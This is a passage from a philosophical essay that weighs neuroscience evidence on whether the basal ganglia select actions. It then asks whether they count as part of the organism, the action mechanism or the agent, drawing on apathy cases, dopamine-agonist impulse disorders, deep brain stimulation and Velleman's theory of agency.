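A pause in SNr firing can release the superior colliculus to move the eyes. Dudman and Krakauer object that the pause does not trigger the movement. When monkeys had to wait before looking at a remembered location, the relevant SNr neurons fell silent long before the eyes moved. This is evidence against the idea that the basal ganglia start movements, but they could still select an action by releasing it and leave another area to start it.

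Experiments that manipulate basal ganglia output and then measure behaviour bear more directly on choice. *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* reviews licking tasks in which inhibiting the endings of SNr fibres in a mouse's thalamus biased its licking towards the opposite side. Activating them stopped the licking or prevented impulsive licks. The selection theory predicts both results. But a one-sided change in vigour might also cause a bias if left and right movements compete and the more vigorous one tends to win.

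Li and Jin (2023), in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action selection*, studied a choice that changes within a single trial. They trained mice to choose between two levers, which retracted and came back after either two or eight seconds. A mouse earned sucrose if it first pressed the left lever after the short wait or the right lever after the long one. After 14 days, ten mice chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. During a long wait, a trained mouse first moved towards the left lever and crossed to the right one after about four seconds.

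Li and Jin recorded 261 neurons in the SNr, and 211 of them changed their firing during correct long trials. Of those 211, 48 per cent became steadily less active and 27 per cent steadily more active. When the researchers tested waits of intermediate length, the difference in activity between the two groups had a correlation of 0.98 with the mice's choices.

Elapsed time and the expected reward also change during a wait, so these neurons' firing might have reflected either one. To check, Li and Jin sometimes extended the wait to 16 seconds, which the mice had never experienced in training. Some mice stayed on the right and others went back to the left, and firing between 8 and 16 seconds differed depending on which lever the mouse would press. When the researchers reversed the rule so that the long wait called for the left lever, the firing patterns reversed too, although the wait was just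 as long. The neurons also fired differently on correct and incorrect trials when the mouse was on the same side, so they did not simply signal its position.

Recordings cannot show whether the SNr causes the choice or receives a signal about a choice made elsewhere, so Li and Jin manipulated the striatal neurons at the start of the direct and indirect pathways. They used light to inhibit or excite these neurons in some mice and destroyed them in others.

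| Manipulation | Direct pathway | Indirect pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | Worse choices | Better choices |
| Excitation | Strengthened the current choice | Worse choices |
| Destruction | Worse choices | Worse choices |

The results for the direct pathway fit the selection theory, but those for the indirect pathway seem contradictory, because inhibiting it helped the mice while destroying it harmed them. In one older theory, the indirect pathway suppresses the wanted action, so weakening it should help. In a rival theory, it suppresses competing actions, so losing it should hurt.

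Li and Jin propose that the indirect pathway contains two interacting subcircuits with opposite effects on the output. In their model, more activity in the direct pathway steadily strengthens a choice, whereas the effect of indirect pathway activity follows an inverted U, helping most at a moderate level. If the indirect pathway is normally more active than this, reducing its activity a little improves choices, while eliminating it makes them worse.

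The vigour and steering accounts do not predict that these manipulations would change which lever a mouse presses. But the correct lever depended on elapsed time, so a manipulation that disturbed the mouse's sense of time would also have caused wrong choices. Exciting the direct pathway also strengthened whichever choice the mouse was making, so the pathway might be amplifying a preference formed elsewhere.

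*Basal ganglia output reflects internally-specified movements* (Lintz and Felsen, 2016) compared movements that mice made in response to a guiding stimulus with equally rewarded movements that they had to specify internally. SNr activity differed between the two before the movement began, so in mice this output nucleus carries information related to the choice early enough to influence it. The GPi in Thura and Cisek's monkeys carried almost no such information, but the species, nucleus and task were all different.

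### Control within a single reach

In *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, Ruan and Yin (2026) trained thirsty mice to reach through a slit for a drop of water. They filmed the paw with two cameras at 500 frames per second and used software to divide each attempt into six parts: lifting the paw, reaching, opening the paw, grasping, retracting and drinking.

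Ruan and Yin recorded overall SNr activity in seven mice and found that it rose during a reach, whereas it should drop if the SNr releases movement by falling silent. During several parts of the reach, activity was higher when the paw moved faster. Silencing the SNr with light for four seconds made the mice reach less, and their remaining movements were slower. Ruan and Yin also used a drug to inhibit the SNr more widely but more mildly. The mice still got the water as often, but their movements were smaller and slower, so they needed more attempts. Exciting the SNr sped up the movements without reducing success.

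Very short disturbances were enough to change a reach. The researchers inhibited the SNr for 12.5 milliseconds in 911 trials with seven mice, and compared these with 761 trials without a pulse. If the pulse came while the mouse was lifting its paw, reaching or opening the paw, the mouse broke off the reach and started again once the SNr had recovered. Pulses during the grasp or the return disrupted the sequence less. Excitatory pulses of the same length, in 1,193 trials with four mice, made the paw move faster and altered its path, but did not change the order of the movements.

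Ruan and Yin also recorded 315 individual neurons in five mice. A simple statistical model could predict the paw's position and speed from moment to moment using the neurons' combined activity. Together with the effects of the pulses, this is good evidence that the basal ganglia control the steering and vigour of movement.

It also challenges the selection theory, mainly because the 2001 model does not predict that reducing the output would stop the wanted movement, or that increasing it would make the movement faster. The rise in output is less of a problem, because the model predicts rising output for the actions that lose.

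A defender of the theory could reply that a small group of neurons falls silent to release the reach, but averaging the activity of all the neurons hides this. Some neurons did become less active, and while the mouse was lifting its paw, they slightly outnumbered those that became more active. Ruan and Yin argue against this explanation because broadly exciting the SNr with drugs should have cancelled any such release but did not prevent reaching. Their results conflict with a recent report that activating the SNr impairs reaching, so the question remains open.

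The pulses show that SNr output can affect whether a reach continues. But the mice also had only one rewarded action available, so the pulses don't show whether SNr output would determine the choice between a reach and some other action. Ruan and Yin still think the SNr plays a part in action selection, as well as controlling vigour and steering.

### Few output neurons and many targets

The small number of neurons in the output nuclei is another problem for a simple system of gates. In one hemisphere of a rat, the striatum has about 2.8 million neurons, while the output nuclei have only about 30,000. These few neurons must influence much larger areas. Using maps of mouse brain connections, Humphries estimates in *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* that the SNr's targets contain 13 to 154 neurons for each SNr neuron. If an output neuron could only be on or off, it would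 convey just one bit at a time.

Humphries suggests that each output neuron instead sets the weight of a whole pattern of inhibition. The neuron connects strongly to some target neurons and weakly to others, and its firing rate scales this pattern up or down. The patterns from different output neurons overlap and add up. In the paper's notation, **f** = **Da**, where **a** lists the output neurons' firing rates, **D** contains their connection strengths, and **f** lists the resulting inhibition of each target.

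A made-up example with two output neurons and three targets shows how this works. Neuron A inhibits the targets with strengths 2, 1 and 0, and neuron B with strengths 0, 1 and 2. At rest, both fire 30 times a second, and every target receives 60 units of inhibition. If A slows to 10 while B speeds up to 50, inhibition falls to 20 units for the first target, stays at 60 for the second and rises to 100 for the third. This pattern needs an increase as well as a decrease in output, whereas simple disinhibition uses only decreases.

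If output neurons can raise their firing rate as well as lower it, a small group of them can also produce many more combinations. If each of 100 neurons can only be on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. If each can fire at, above or below its resting rate, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Humphries simulated how such an output could direct the eyes. The model's superior colliculus was a 20-by-20 grid of locations. A separate gate for each location would need 400 output neurons, but the model used 40, one for each row and one for each column. To release a location, the neurons for its row and column paused. A rival target in the same column also lost some of its inhibition, so the model could prepare two eye movements at once. Extra firing by the neuron for the rival's row prevented this.

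In this simulation, the output still selects a target. In another, changes in five output neurons sent 200 simulated cortical neurons through different sequences of activity, which could correspond to different actions or to different ways of performing one action. Humphries describes the theory as neutral on whether the output selects actions or specifies their details. On this view, the meaning of an output signal depends on the area that receives it, so the same nuclei could affect choice through one area and speed through another.

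The theory explains why researchers find so many kinds of signal in such small nuclei, but the evidence for it so far comes mostly from simulations. It predicts that an output neuron will fire in nearly the same way each time an animal repeats an action. Humphries knows of no convincing data for or against this prediction.

### Learning from actions that other areas chose

The basal ganglia also learn. Dopamine release in the striatum rises when an outcome is better than expected and falls when it is worse, and these changes alter the connections from the cortex to striatal neurons. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual picture of action selection is inconsistent with the known rules for how these connections change.

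A connection between a cortical neuron and a striatal neuron changes only if both have been active. A rise in dopamine then strengthens the connection if the striatal neuron is in the direct pathway, and a fall strengthens it if the neuron is in the indirect pathway.

Suppose a mouse presses the right-hand lever of two and gets less reward than it expected, so its dopamine falls. In the usual picture, the active striatal neurons are direct-pathway neurons that promote pressing right and indirect-pathway neurons that suppress pressing left. The fall in dopamine strengthens the connections to the neurons that suppress pressing left, so the mouse becomes more likely to press right again. The fall may also weaken the neurons that promote pressing right, but in simulations this correction was often too small.

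The mathematics shows what is missing. Let D be the activity of the direct-pathway neurons for an action, I the activity of the indirect-pathway neurons for the same action, and δ the change in dopamine. The support for the action is D − I. In the simplest version of the learning rules, D changes in proportion to δD, and I changes in proportion to −δI. The change in support is therefore

Δ(D − I) ∝ δD − (−δI) = δ(D + I).

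Selection of an action depends on the difference in activity between the neurons that promote it and the neurons that suppress it, but learning depends on the sum of their activity. The striatum needs a large sum to learn that an action was a mistake, so both groups of neurons should be active for that action.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that an efference copy causes this. An efference copy is a signal to a brain area indicating which action has been selected. In their model, it arrives after the selection and excites both groups of neurons for the chosen action. In the table's example, δ = −1 and the copy adds 2 to each group.

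| | Right lever, chosen | Left lever |
|---|---|---|
| Activity without a copy | D = 1, I = 0 | D = 0, I = 1 |
| Change in support | −1 | −1 |
| Activity with a copy | D = 3, I = 2 | D = 0, I = 1 |
| Change in support | −5 | −1 |

The copy makes pressing right lose much more support than pressing left. Without it, both levers would lose the same amount, and the mouse would learn nothing about which was wrong. The copy leaves D − I at 1 for the right lever, so it does not interfere with selection while the striatum is learning.

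Recordings from freely moving mice supported the proposal. Just before an action, the direct-pathway neurons linked to it tended to be more active than usual, while the indirect-pathway neurons linked to it were less active. Once the action began, both groups became more active. The pattern also appeared in the four mice in which the researchers recorded both groups at the same time.

The copy would also let the striatum learn from actions it did not choose. The motor cortex and cerebellum can drive behaviour without the basal ganglia, and the animal can still learn from the results. Machine learning researchers call this off-policy learning, because the learner improves its own choices using the outcomes of choices made in another way.

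This works only if dopamine carries a suitable signal. In a standard model, the signal is δ = r + V(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward, V(s) the value of the previous situation and V(s′) the value of the present one. If other areas control behaviour, V(s) reflects how well those areas usually do, and is a poor guide to what would happen if the striatum were in charge. Lindsey and colleagues replace V(s) with Q(s, a), the expected value of taking action a in the previous situation. They simulated a striatum that shared control with a second pathway, which favoured correct actions. When the striatum had only weak control, it learned with the action-specific signal but not with the standard one. The action-specific signal also fit dopamine recordings from mice better.

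In Lindsey and colleagues' model, the difference between the two pathways still influences which action the animal takes, so they do not claim that other areas do all the choosing. But their work makes some evidence for selection harder to interpret, because an action signal in the striatum might be a copy of a decision already made. Dudman and Krakauer mention a possible case in the SNr, where the strongest bursts during grooming came after the first movement had begun. A signal that precedes the movement is better evidence for selection, and a manipulation that changes the choice is better still.

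### What each account would do to the precedent

The evidence supports a modest version of premise 1, that the basal ganglia help select some actions. Stimulation can bias choices, and damage to either pathway made Li and Jin's mice choose worse. The selection theory never required a single switch that makes every choice, and the evidence does not support one.

If the basal ganglia do arbitrate between distant systems, they are a distinct selector and the precedent holds, even though the cortex determines which of two targets a monkey reaches for.

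If choices emerge from a loop, as Mirzazadeh and colleagues suggest, the precedent becomes weaker. The basal ganglia would share the work of selection with the cortical areas that produce the proposals, so they would be a poor example of a component that selects by itself among proposals from elsewhere. Humphries's theory leaves both possibilities open, since a pattern of inhibition might settle a competition or only bias it.

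In Lindsey and colleagues' model, the striatum helps select actions and also learns which ones are worth taking. This supports the objection to premise 3 that the basal ganglia are part of the animal because they learn, not because they select actions.

On the urgency account, the cortex would choose the action and the basal ganglia would control how soon. The weak use would then need a different selector, and the cortex is a poor replacement because it also generates the proposals. The superior colliculus is another candidate. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute describes an experiment in which researchers inactivated the colliculus on one side of the brain, and the subjects had trouble ending their deliberation in favour of one choice but not the other. This suggests that the colliculus helps turn deliberation into commitment. But it also issues commands to move the eyes and head,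 so it is not clearly separate from what it would select.

If the basal ganglia control only vigour or steering, they shape an action that has already been selected. They would still be part of the animal, as the muscles are, and premise 2 would be no less secure. But they would not be an example of a selector inside an agent, and the argument would need another precedent.

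## What makes the basal ganglia part of the animal and part of the agent

Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that the basal ganglia are part of the agent because they select actions. People might mean at least three things by calling something part of an agent, and whether the premise is true could depend on which they mean.

### The liver, the basal ganglia and the person

Calling the basal ganglia part of the animal might mean that they are part of its living body. The liver is part of a rat in this sense. It supplies sugar that the rat's muscles and brain burn, but it doesn't determine whether the rat uses that energy to feed or to run away.

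People who call a brain structure part of the agent might mean that it is part of the mechanism that produces the animal's actions. The basal ganglia are very probably part of this mechanism, because disturbing them changes what an animal does or how it moves.

Or they might mean that it is the thing that decides. A woman who turns down a job after thinking about it for a week has made a decision, and she is not an organ in her body or a component in her brain. Her liver has not made a decision, and it would be strange to say that her basal ganglia have.

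"Deciding" can also mean less than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from involuntary behaviour, through goal-directed activity such as a spider's, to the autonomous acts of self-conscious human agents. A rat that gives up chocolate to escape a robot acts at least as purposefully as a spider. Many people would say that it decides to run, but the decision is made by the rat rather than by a few nuclei in its head.

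Premise 2, that the basal ganglia are part of the agent, is therefore true if "agent" means the organism and probably true if it means the mechanism. The premise is false if it means that the basal ganglia themselves decide. Premise 3 could be false for the organism and still true for the mechanism.

### What makes something part of an organism

Biologists and philosophers have proposed many tests for what counts as one organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* cites two historians who found 23 criteria in two centuries of literature, and Clarke (2010), in *The Problem of Biological Individuality*, lists 13 serious candidates. Most are meant for hard cases, such as a fungus in Michigan that spread over 15 hectares. One team used genetic evidence to declare it the largest organism in the world, and a critic replied that a fragmented clone without a clear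 boundary is not a single individual. But a test for where an organism ends also tests what belongs to it, and four of these criteria are useful here.

The parts of an organism share a metabolism, meaning they work together to take in and use matter and energy. *Ellen Clarke’s The Units of Life*, Dupré's (2026) review of Clarke's later book, defends this criterion against her complaint that it gives no precise boundaries. In Dupré's view, living things are processes, like rivers, so nobody should expect to count them precisely.

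Many organisms also develop from a single cell, so their cells are genetically identical apart from later mutations. This removes a reason for the cells to compete with one another.

Another reason to count something as part of an animal is that its reproduction depends on the animal's. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They now pass to the next generation only with the cell around them, so whatever harms the cell's line of descent also harms theirs.

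Pradeu (2010), in *What is An Organism?*, works out immune tolerance in the most detail as a ground for counting something as part of an organism. Pradeu argues that the immune system responds to molecular patterns that differ strongly from those it usually encounters, wherever they come from. He rejects the older theory that it attacks whatever is foreign and spares whatever is the body's own, because immune cells routinely react to the body's own cells and eat the dying ones, while the body tolerates many foreign things, including gut bacteria and a fetus. Immune cells constantly interact with every part of an organism at a medium strength. A cell dies if the interaction is very weak, and the immune system may destroy or reject its target if the interaction is very strong.

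Pradeu requires a part to be present in the body and tolerated by the immune system. Tolerance alone is not enough, because identical twins can accept each other's organs without being one organism. If one twin donates a kidney to the other, the kidney becomes part of the recipient.

These grounds disagree about some cases, but not about the basal ganglia:

| | Basal ganglia | Liver | Gut bacteria | Kidney from an unrelated donor |
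|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Development from the same cell | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Immune tolerance | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the body accepts it |
| Shared reproductive fate | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |

All of these grounds apply to the liver, which selects no actions. They would also apply to the basal ganglia if the basal ganglia selected nothing, because the basal ganglia would still use the body's sugar and oxygen, descend from the same fertilised egg, live under the same immune system and depend on the same sperm or eggs to pass on their genes. When researchers used a drug to silence part of the GPi in monkeys, the nucleus could not do its normal work until the drug wore off, but it was still part of the monkey during that time.

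*The immunological self* argues that immunological theories are only vague metaphors and give no valid test for what an organism is. If so, the immune row should be removed from the table, but the basal ganglia still count as part of the animal under the other three.

Premise 3 is more plausible on one evolutionary view. Clarke describes a proposal by the biologist Andy Gardner in which natural selection has shaped every part of an organism to serve the reproductive success of the whole. If the ancestors of rats survived because their basal ganglia were good at selecting actions, then selecting actions helps explain why rats have basal ganglia. But on this view, any useful contribution is enough to make something part of the animal. The liver qualifies by clearing poisons from the blood, and the basal ganglia could qualify by learning from rewards or setting the speed of a reach.

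The same reply applies to the popular idea that an organism is a functionally integrated whole, meaning that its parts work together. Clarke and Pradeu both find this idea too vague to settle hard cases, since a team of mechanics at a racetrack is also well integrated. Even a precise version would not single out action selection from the many ways parts can work together. Premise 3 is therefore false as a claim about the organism.

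### Controlling action as a reason for belonging to the agent

A defender of premise 3 can accept all this and reply that it concerns the animal rather than the agent. An agent is something that acts, so a thing is part of an agent because it helps control action. The basal ganglia do this and the liver does not, which is why it seems odd to call the liver part of the agent even though it is plainly part of the body.

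This reply has to distinguish controlling action from making it possible, because every action ends if the heart stops, and severe liver disease can cloud a person's thinking. Philosophers of science often use a two-way test to tell the components of a mechanism from the things that keep it running. Changing a component should change the activity, and changing the activity should change what the component does. A rat's heart beats faster when the rat runs, but its beat doesn't depend on which of two levers the rat presses.

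The basal ganglia pass this test in Li and Jin's experiments with mice. Manipulating the pathways changed which lever the mice chose, and reversing the rule for the levers reversed the firing patterns in the SNr.

However, the basal ganglia would also meet the test if they controlled only urgency, vigour or steering, provided the activity were the timing or form of the movement. Muscles meet it on the same terms. The reply therefore justifies the premise that the basal ganglia are part of the agent because they help to control its actions, which is different from the original premise. Selecting actions is one way of helping to control them, and the reply gives no reason to treat it as special.

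This may still be enough for the argument from precedent, which needs only some ground that software could share. Software could not share metabolism or immune tolerance, but it might share control of action. Whether control of action is the right ground depends partly on what happens to people when the basal ganglia malfunction.

### People who rarely start anything themselves

In 1981, the neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients who could think and act when someone prompted them but rarely started anything on their own. Neurologists now call this auto-activation deficit, among other names. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported on eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, particularly in the globus pallidus. The patients lost their drive but kept their intellect, and their movement problems were mild or absent. Some also had compulsions.

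Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his swimming pool, took a couple of strokes and stopped. He sank to the bottom and realised he was drowning. He knew a few strong kicks would save him, but he did not kick. Then his daughter dived in after him, and when he saw her, he pushed himself to the surface. He later said he just hadn't wanted to swim any more. Another patient, an 18-year-old woman, sat in the sun for hours and suffered second-degree burns, although she felt the heat.

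Mr. M had two large brain tumours, only one of which pressed on the basal ganglia, so other damage may have contributed to his condition. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a cleaner case, KD, a 41-year-old man whose GPi had been damaged on both sides by strokes. His strength, coordination and intelligence were normal, and he was not depressed. But he had been outgoing, and now he spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He lost his job and did not apply for unemployment benefit. He scored 8 out of 12 on an apathy scale where anything above 4 is abnormal.

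The researchers gave KD a task in which a light turned from red to amber to green, and he had to look at a target as soon as possible after the light turned green. The reward started at 150 pence and fell by about 63 per cent every 100 milliseconds. An eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to prepare, so people who waited for the green light typically moved 280 milliseconds after it and earned about 9 pence. Moving after 63 milliseconds earned about 80 pence, but it required guessing when the light would change, and moving too early cost 10 pence.

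Healthy volunteers guessed on 42 per cent of trials and got the timing right on half of those. KD guessed on 8 per cent and was right on about 2 per cent. In another task, the target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid money. The volunteers looked towards the paying side 13 milliseconds faster on average, whereas KD showed no real difference.

An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, KD began to guess more often, and by the end of the session he was guessing on 43 per cent of trials. He also looked 27 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side. Both effects largely disappeared during a break from medication. KD then took ropinirole, which stimulates dopamine receptors directly. His apathy score fell to 4, he talked more freely and took more interest in his surroundings, and he found a job.

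KD was one patient, and practice probably made him somewhat faster. But the effects disappeared when he stopped the drug, which is good evidence that dopamine made most of the difference, because gains from practice would not have disappeared so neatly with the drug. Caution, rather than lack of motivation, might explain why he avoided guesses, but not why he was no faster towards money in the second task, where he had nothing to lose.

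*Disconnecting force from money* compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 people with untreated Parkinson's disease. When the researchers told them how hard to squeeze a grip, the two groups did equally well. When the force of the squeeze determined how much money they could win, the patients with Parkinson's squeezed harder for larger sums, but those with auto-activation deficit did not. The skin of the patients with auto-activation deficit still responded to the sums, as it does when people are emotionally aroused. They seem to have registered the value of the money, but it did not affect how hard they squeezed.

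These findings are consistent with the idea that the basal ganglia help to turn motives into action, but they don't show that selection is what fails. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* reports Levy and Dubois's proposal that the damage weakens a signal the prefrontal cortex needs to select and validate thoughts or behaviours. But a loss of vigour could also explain why money did not speed up KD's eye movements or strengthen the patients' grip.

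Like the silencing experiments in monkeys, the location of KD's damage is a problem for the simplest selection theory. Losing part of the GPi should have released actions, but KD did less. Adam and colleagues note that part of the nucleus survived and suggest that the damage may have disturbed communication between regions of the striatum. The effect also seems to depend on which part of the GPi is lost. KD's damage was mostly in areas connected with parts of the prefrontal cortex that evaluate rewards, and *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* reports that most such patients have damage in the regions of the GPi linked to thought and emotion. The monkeys that reached more slowly had lost the use of the GPi's motor region.

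Another patient suggests that starting actions and planning them can fail separately. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed LD, a 26-year-old man whose brain had gone without oxygen after a heroin overdose. At first he spoke and acted only when prompted, and when doctors asked what was in his mind, he said it was completely empty. Over the next three years, he began to choose films and go shopping again, and he reported having dreams. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent, while his difficulties with planning and flexible thinking hardly changed. LD also had damage outside the basal ganglia, so his case is weak evidence about what each nucleus does.

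The circuit that failed in these patients is part of the mechanism that normally produces a person's actions. Without it, they could still understand their situation and answer questions sensibly, which counts against saying that the circuit is the person who decides. Their prompted actions also look like their own. Mr. M moved his own limbs when he swam to the surface, and he did so because he saw his daughter.

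It is harder to say whether his sinking was his own doing. He described wanting to sink, or at least not wanting to swim. But he had no reason to stay at the bottom and did not claim to have one. It seems more accurate to say that he failed to act than that he chose to drown.

The prompts are also a problem for the idea that controlling action is enough to make something part of an agent. Mr. M's family had to tell him to eat, dress and shower, and his wife believed he would otherwise have starved. Although she was not part of Mr. M, her prompts did some of what his basal ganglia used to do, and whether he ate dinner depended on them. Her prompts would also pass the two-way test, since she prompted him when he stopped and not when he carried on.

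The best response is probably that Mr. M's wife influenced him through what he heard and understood. She gave him something to respond to, whereas his basal ganglia were part of how he responded. So part of an agent has to help control action without first communicating with the agent from outside. This excludes Mr. M's wife but not drugs or electrodes, which also bypass a person's understanding.

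### When a drug changes what a person pursues

Ropinirole is a dopamine agonist, a type of drug that doctors prescribe mainly for the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. It helped KD to look for work. In other people, dopamine agonists can cause impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, buying, eating and sexual behaviour.

The largest study interviewed 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that researchers selected them at random from clinic patients in the United States and Canada, and that a drug manufacturer supported the study. According to MDedge, 17 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 7 per cent of those not taking one. For gambling, the figures were 3.5 and 1.6 per cent.

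A comparison at one point in time could mislead, because doctors may give agonists to patients who were already more likely to gamble. But when Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) followed 156 patients in Luxembourg for two years in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, impulse control disorders became more common among those taking agonists, which makes prescribing choices less likely to be the whole explanation.

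Doctors also prescribe these drugs for benign pituitary tumours, so the drugs' effects can be separated from those of Parkinson's disease. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* found that patients with these tumours had 2.39 times the odds of an impulse control disorder if they took an agonist. For gambling alone, the odds ratio was 1.94, but the uncertainty interval was 0.84 to 4.49, so these data don't show whether the drugs affect gambling in this group. Overall, the evidence that agonists cause impulse control disorders is strong, and gambling is well documented in Parkinson's disease.

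Most people who take the drugs do not become gamblers. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) suggests that the drugs overstimulate a dopamine pathway involved in reward, in people whose systems for motivation and restraint are already vulnerable. If that is right, the drug changes how attractive gambling is, or how hard it is to resist, and the patient's own brain produces the behaviour. The drug does not become part of the patient, any more than coffee does. The patient's basal ganglia remain part of both the patient and the mechanism behind the gambling.

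Courts have sometimes treated the gambling as if it were not the person's own action. *Capacity, control and responsibility in Parkinson's disease patients with impulse control disorders* (Dawson, Michael and colleagues, 2019), a study of the views of neurological and psychiatric experts, cites past criminal cases in Commonwealth countries involving patients on these drugs. The courts appeared to accept that the patients had irresistible impulses and had completely lost control, though courts are generally sceptical when people addicted to other drugs make similar claims.

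An action can be a person's own even if it depends on a drug's effect on the basal ganglia. KD looked for work because ropinirole changed how his brain responded to rewards, and few people would deny that the job search was his. Something other than the drug's effect must therefore distinguish him from a compulsive gambler.

A common suggestion is that an action is a person's own if they identify with the desire behind it. This would count KD's job search as his own and exclude the gambling of someone who hates every bet. *The Degradation Drug*, in The American Scholar, describes a harder case. Hannah, who did not have Parkinson's disease, took the agonist pramipexole along with several other psychiatric drugs and felt terrific. No one had warned her about impulse control problems, and she didn't realise that the drug might be responsible for her new personality. She presumably identified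 with her desires at the time, so the suggestion would count her impulses as her own. If they were not, identifying with a desire is not enough to make an action one's own.

An alternative test is whether a person can still respond to reasons, for instance by stopping when the losses become serious. This separates the cases better, because a gambler who ruins a family and cannot stop has lost an ability that KD regained. It also makes ownership a matter of degree, which the courts in the Commonwealth cases did not seem to do. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* cites evidence that more than half of patients on agonists have periods of impaired control within five years, and control is unlikely to vanish completely in all of them.

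So a mechanism can be part of an agent even when it produces actions the agent disowns. Arguing that a selector is part of an agent doesn't require showing that each of its selections expresses what the agent really wants.

### A device inside the circuit

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and a battery-powered device sends electrical pulses through them. For Parkinson's disease, the electrodes often go into the subthalamic nucleus. In the 2001 model, this nucleus supplies the broad excitation that restrains every action, so stimulation that weakened this effect would make some actions easier to release. How stimulation works in patients is more complicated and still disputed.

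*Binge Eating in Parkinson's Disease* surveyed 96 patients at a clinic in Florida, of whom nine overate. Four of the nine (44 per cent) had received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, compared with 14 per cent of the other patients. Nearly equal shares of the two groups were taking a dopamine agonist, so these drugs do not obviously explain the difference. But the number of overeaters was small, and patients who have surgery may differ from other patients in many ways. *The Pathophysiology of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Balarajah and Cavanna, 2013) reviewed 16 studies of medication, brain imaging, genes and stimulation, and concluded that influences from both inside and outside the patient may contribute to these disorders.

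Stimulation can also lead to the opposite problem, apathy. Because it improves movement, doctors often reduce a patient's dopamine drugs after surgery. Adam and colleagues cite a study in which some patients then became apathetic and recovered on ropinirole, a dopamine drug. The reduction in medication may have caused their apathy, so it is hard to tell from a change in someone's behaviour what the device itself has done.

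The subthalamic nucleus is part of the patient before and after the operation. The device's status is less obvious. It meets none of the four grounds for belonging to an organism. It runs on a battery, it did not grow from the fertilised egg, and the patient's children will not inherit it. The body may tolerate the electrodes, but Pradeu requires continuous interaction between immune cells and a part's molecular patterns, which a wire does not have in the way a cell does.

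Yet the device bypasses the patient's understanding and affects how the patient acts, so it comes close to being part of the mechanism of action. If it sends the same pulses whatever the patient is doing, it fails half of the two-way test, because changing the behaviour does not change the pulses, even though changing the pulses can change the behaviour. Such a device is better described as adjusting the circuit than as belonging to it, much as ropinirole adjusted KD's.

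Some newer stimulators record brain activity and adjust their pulses in response. These devices may pass both halves of the test, and if they do, it is hard to find a principled reason to exclude them from the mechanism. They would then be part of what produces the person's actions without being part of the organism. Since the liver is part of the organism but not the mechanism, neither kind of belonging would imply the other.

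As with the drugs, the device's involvement does not determine whether an action is the person's own. Someone who pours a cup of tea once the device has stopped their hand from shaking is acting on their own behalf. Someone who cannot stop eating after the same operation may not be, but that would be because they have lost control, not because they have an implant.

### Velleman and the motive that takes the agent's part

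None of these cases implies that the basal ganglia are the person who decides. A well-known argument in the philosophy of action seems to imply this, because it holds that the agent is something in the mind that settles conflicts between motives.

Velleman (1992), in *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, starts from a standard account of action, in which a person wants something and believes that a certain action will bring it about. This desire and belief cause an intention, which causes the body to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that explaining action through desires and beliefs remains common in ethics and the philosophy of mind, though many philosophers of action now think that intentions are something more than desires and beliefs. Velleman objects that the person does nothing in this account and is only the place where desires and beliefs bring about a movement.

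Velleman illustrates this with someone who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke sharper and sharper replies until the two part in anger. Later the person realises that old grievances had already produced a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made the replies so hurtful. As in the standard account, a desire caused an intention, which caused the behaviour. But the person could fairly attribute the replies to their resentment rather than to themselves.

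According to Velleman, the missing element was the agent's part in a full action. An agent steps back from competing motives, considers which of them gives the better reason to act, and adds their own force to that one. Velleman wants to explain this without an extra kind of cause outside the ordinary course of events, so something in the mind must play the agent's part. Velleman proposes that it is a motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire leads the person to examine their other motives. When one of them seems to give the best reason, the desire adds its own force to that motive.

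Suppose, with made-up numbers, that resentment supports ending the friendship with a strength of 0.6 and affection supports keeping it with a strength of 0.5. If nothing else happens, the person ends the friendship. If the person reflects and judges that affection gives the better reason, the desire to act in accordance with reasons might add 0.2 to affection's strength, raising it to 0.7, and the person keeps the friendship. On Velleman's account, the added 0.2 is what we think of as the person's own contribution.

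A person can step back from resentment or affection and ask whether to act on it. Stepping back from the desire to act in accordance with reasons is much harder, because anyone who asks whether there is good reason to follow that desire is already moved by it. Velleman therefore thinks this desire can stand in for the agent when other motives cannot.

If the agent's role is to adjudicate between motives, a brain mechanism that settles competitions between proposals looks like a strong candidate for that role. The basal ganglia would then be the whole agent, or the nearest thing to one in the brain.

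But Velleman's adjudicator judges which motive gives the better reason, and the selection theory leaves that judgement to other parts of the brain. The basal ganglia receive only saliences, so they would select affection because its salience was 0.7 and resentment's was 0.6. The judgement that affection gave the better reason would have happened earlier, wherever the extra 0.2 came from. Velleman's motive helps determine salience, and the selector compares the totals.

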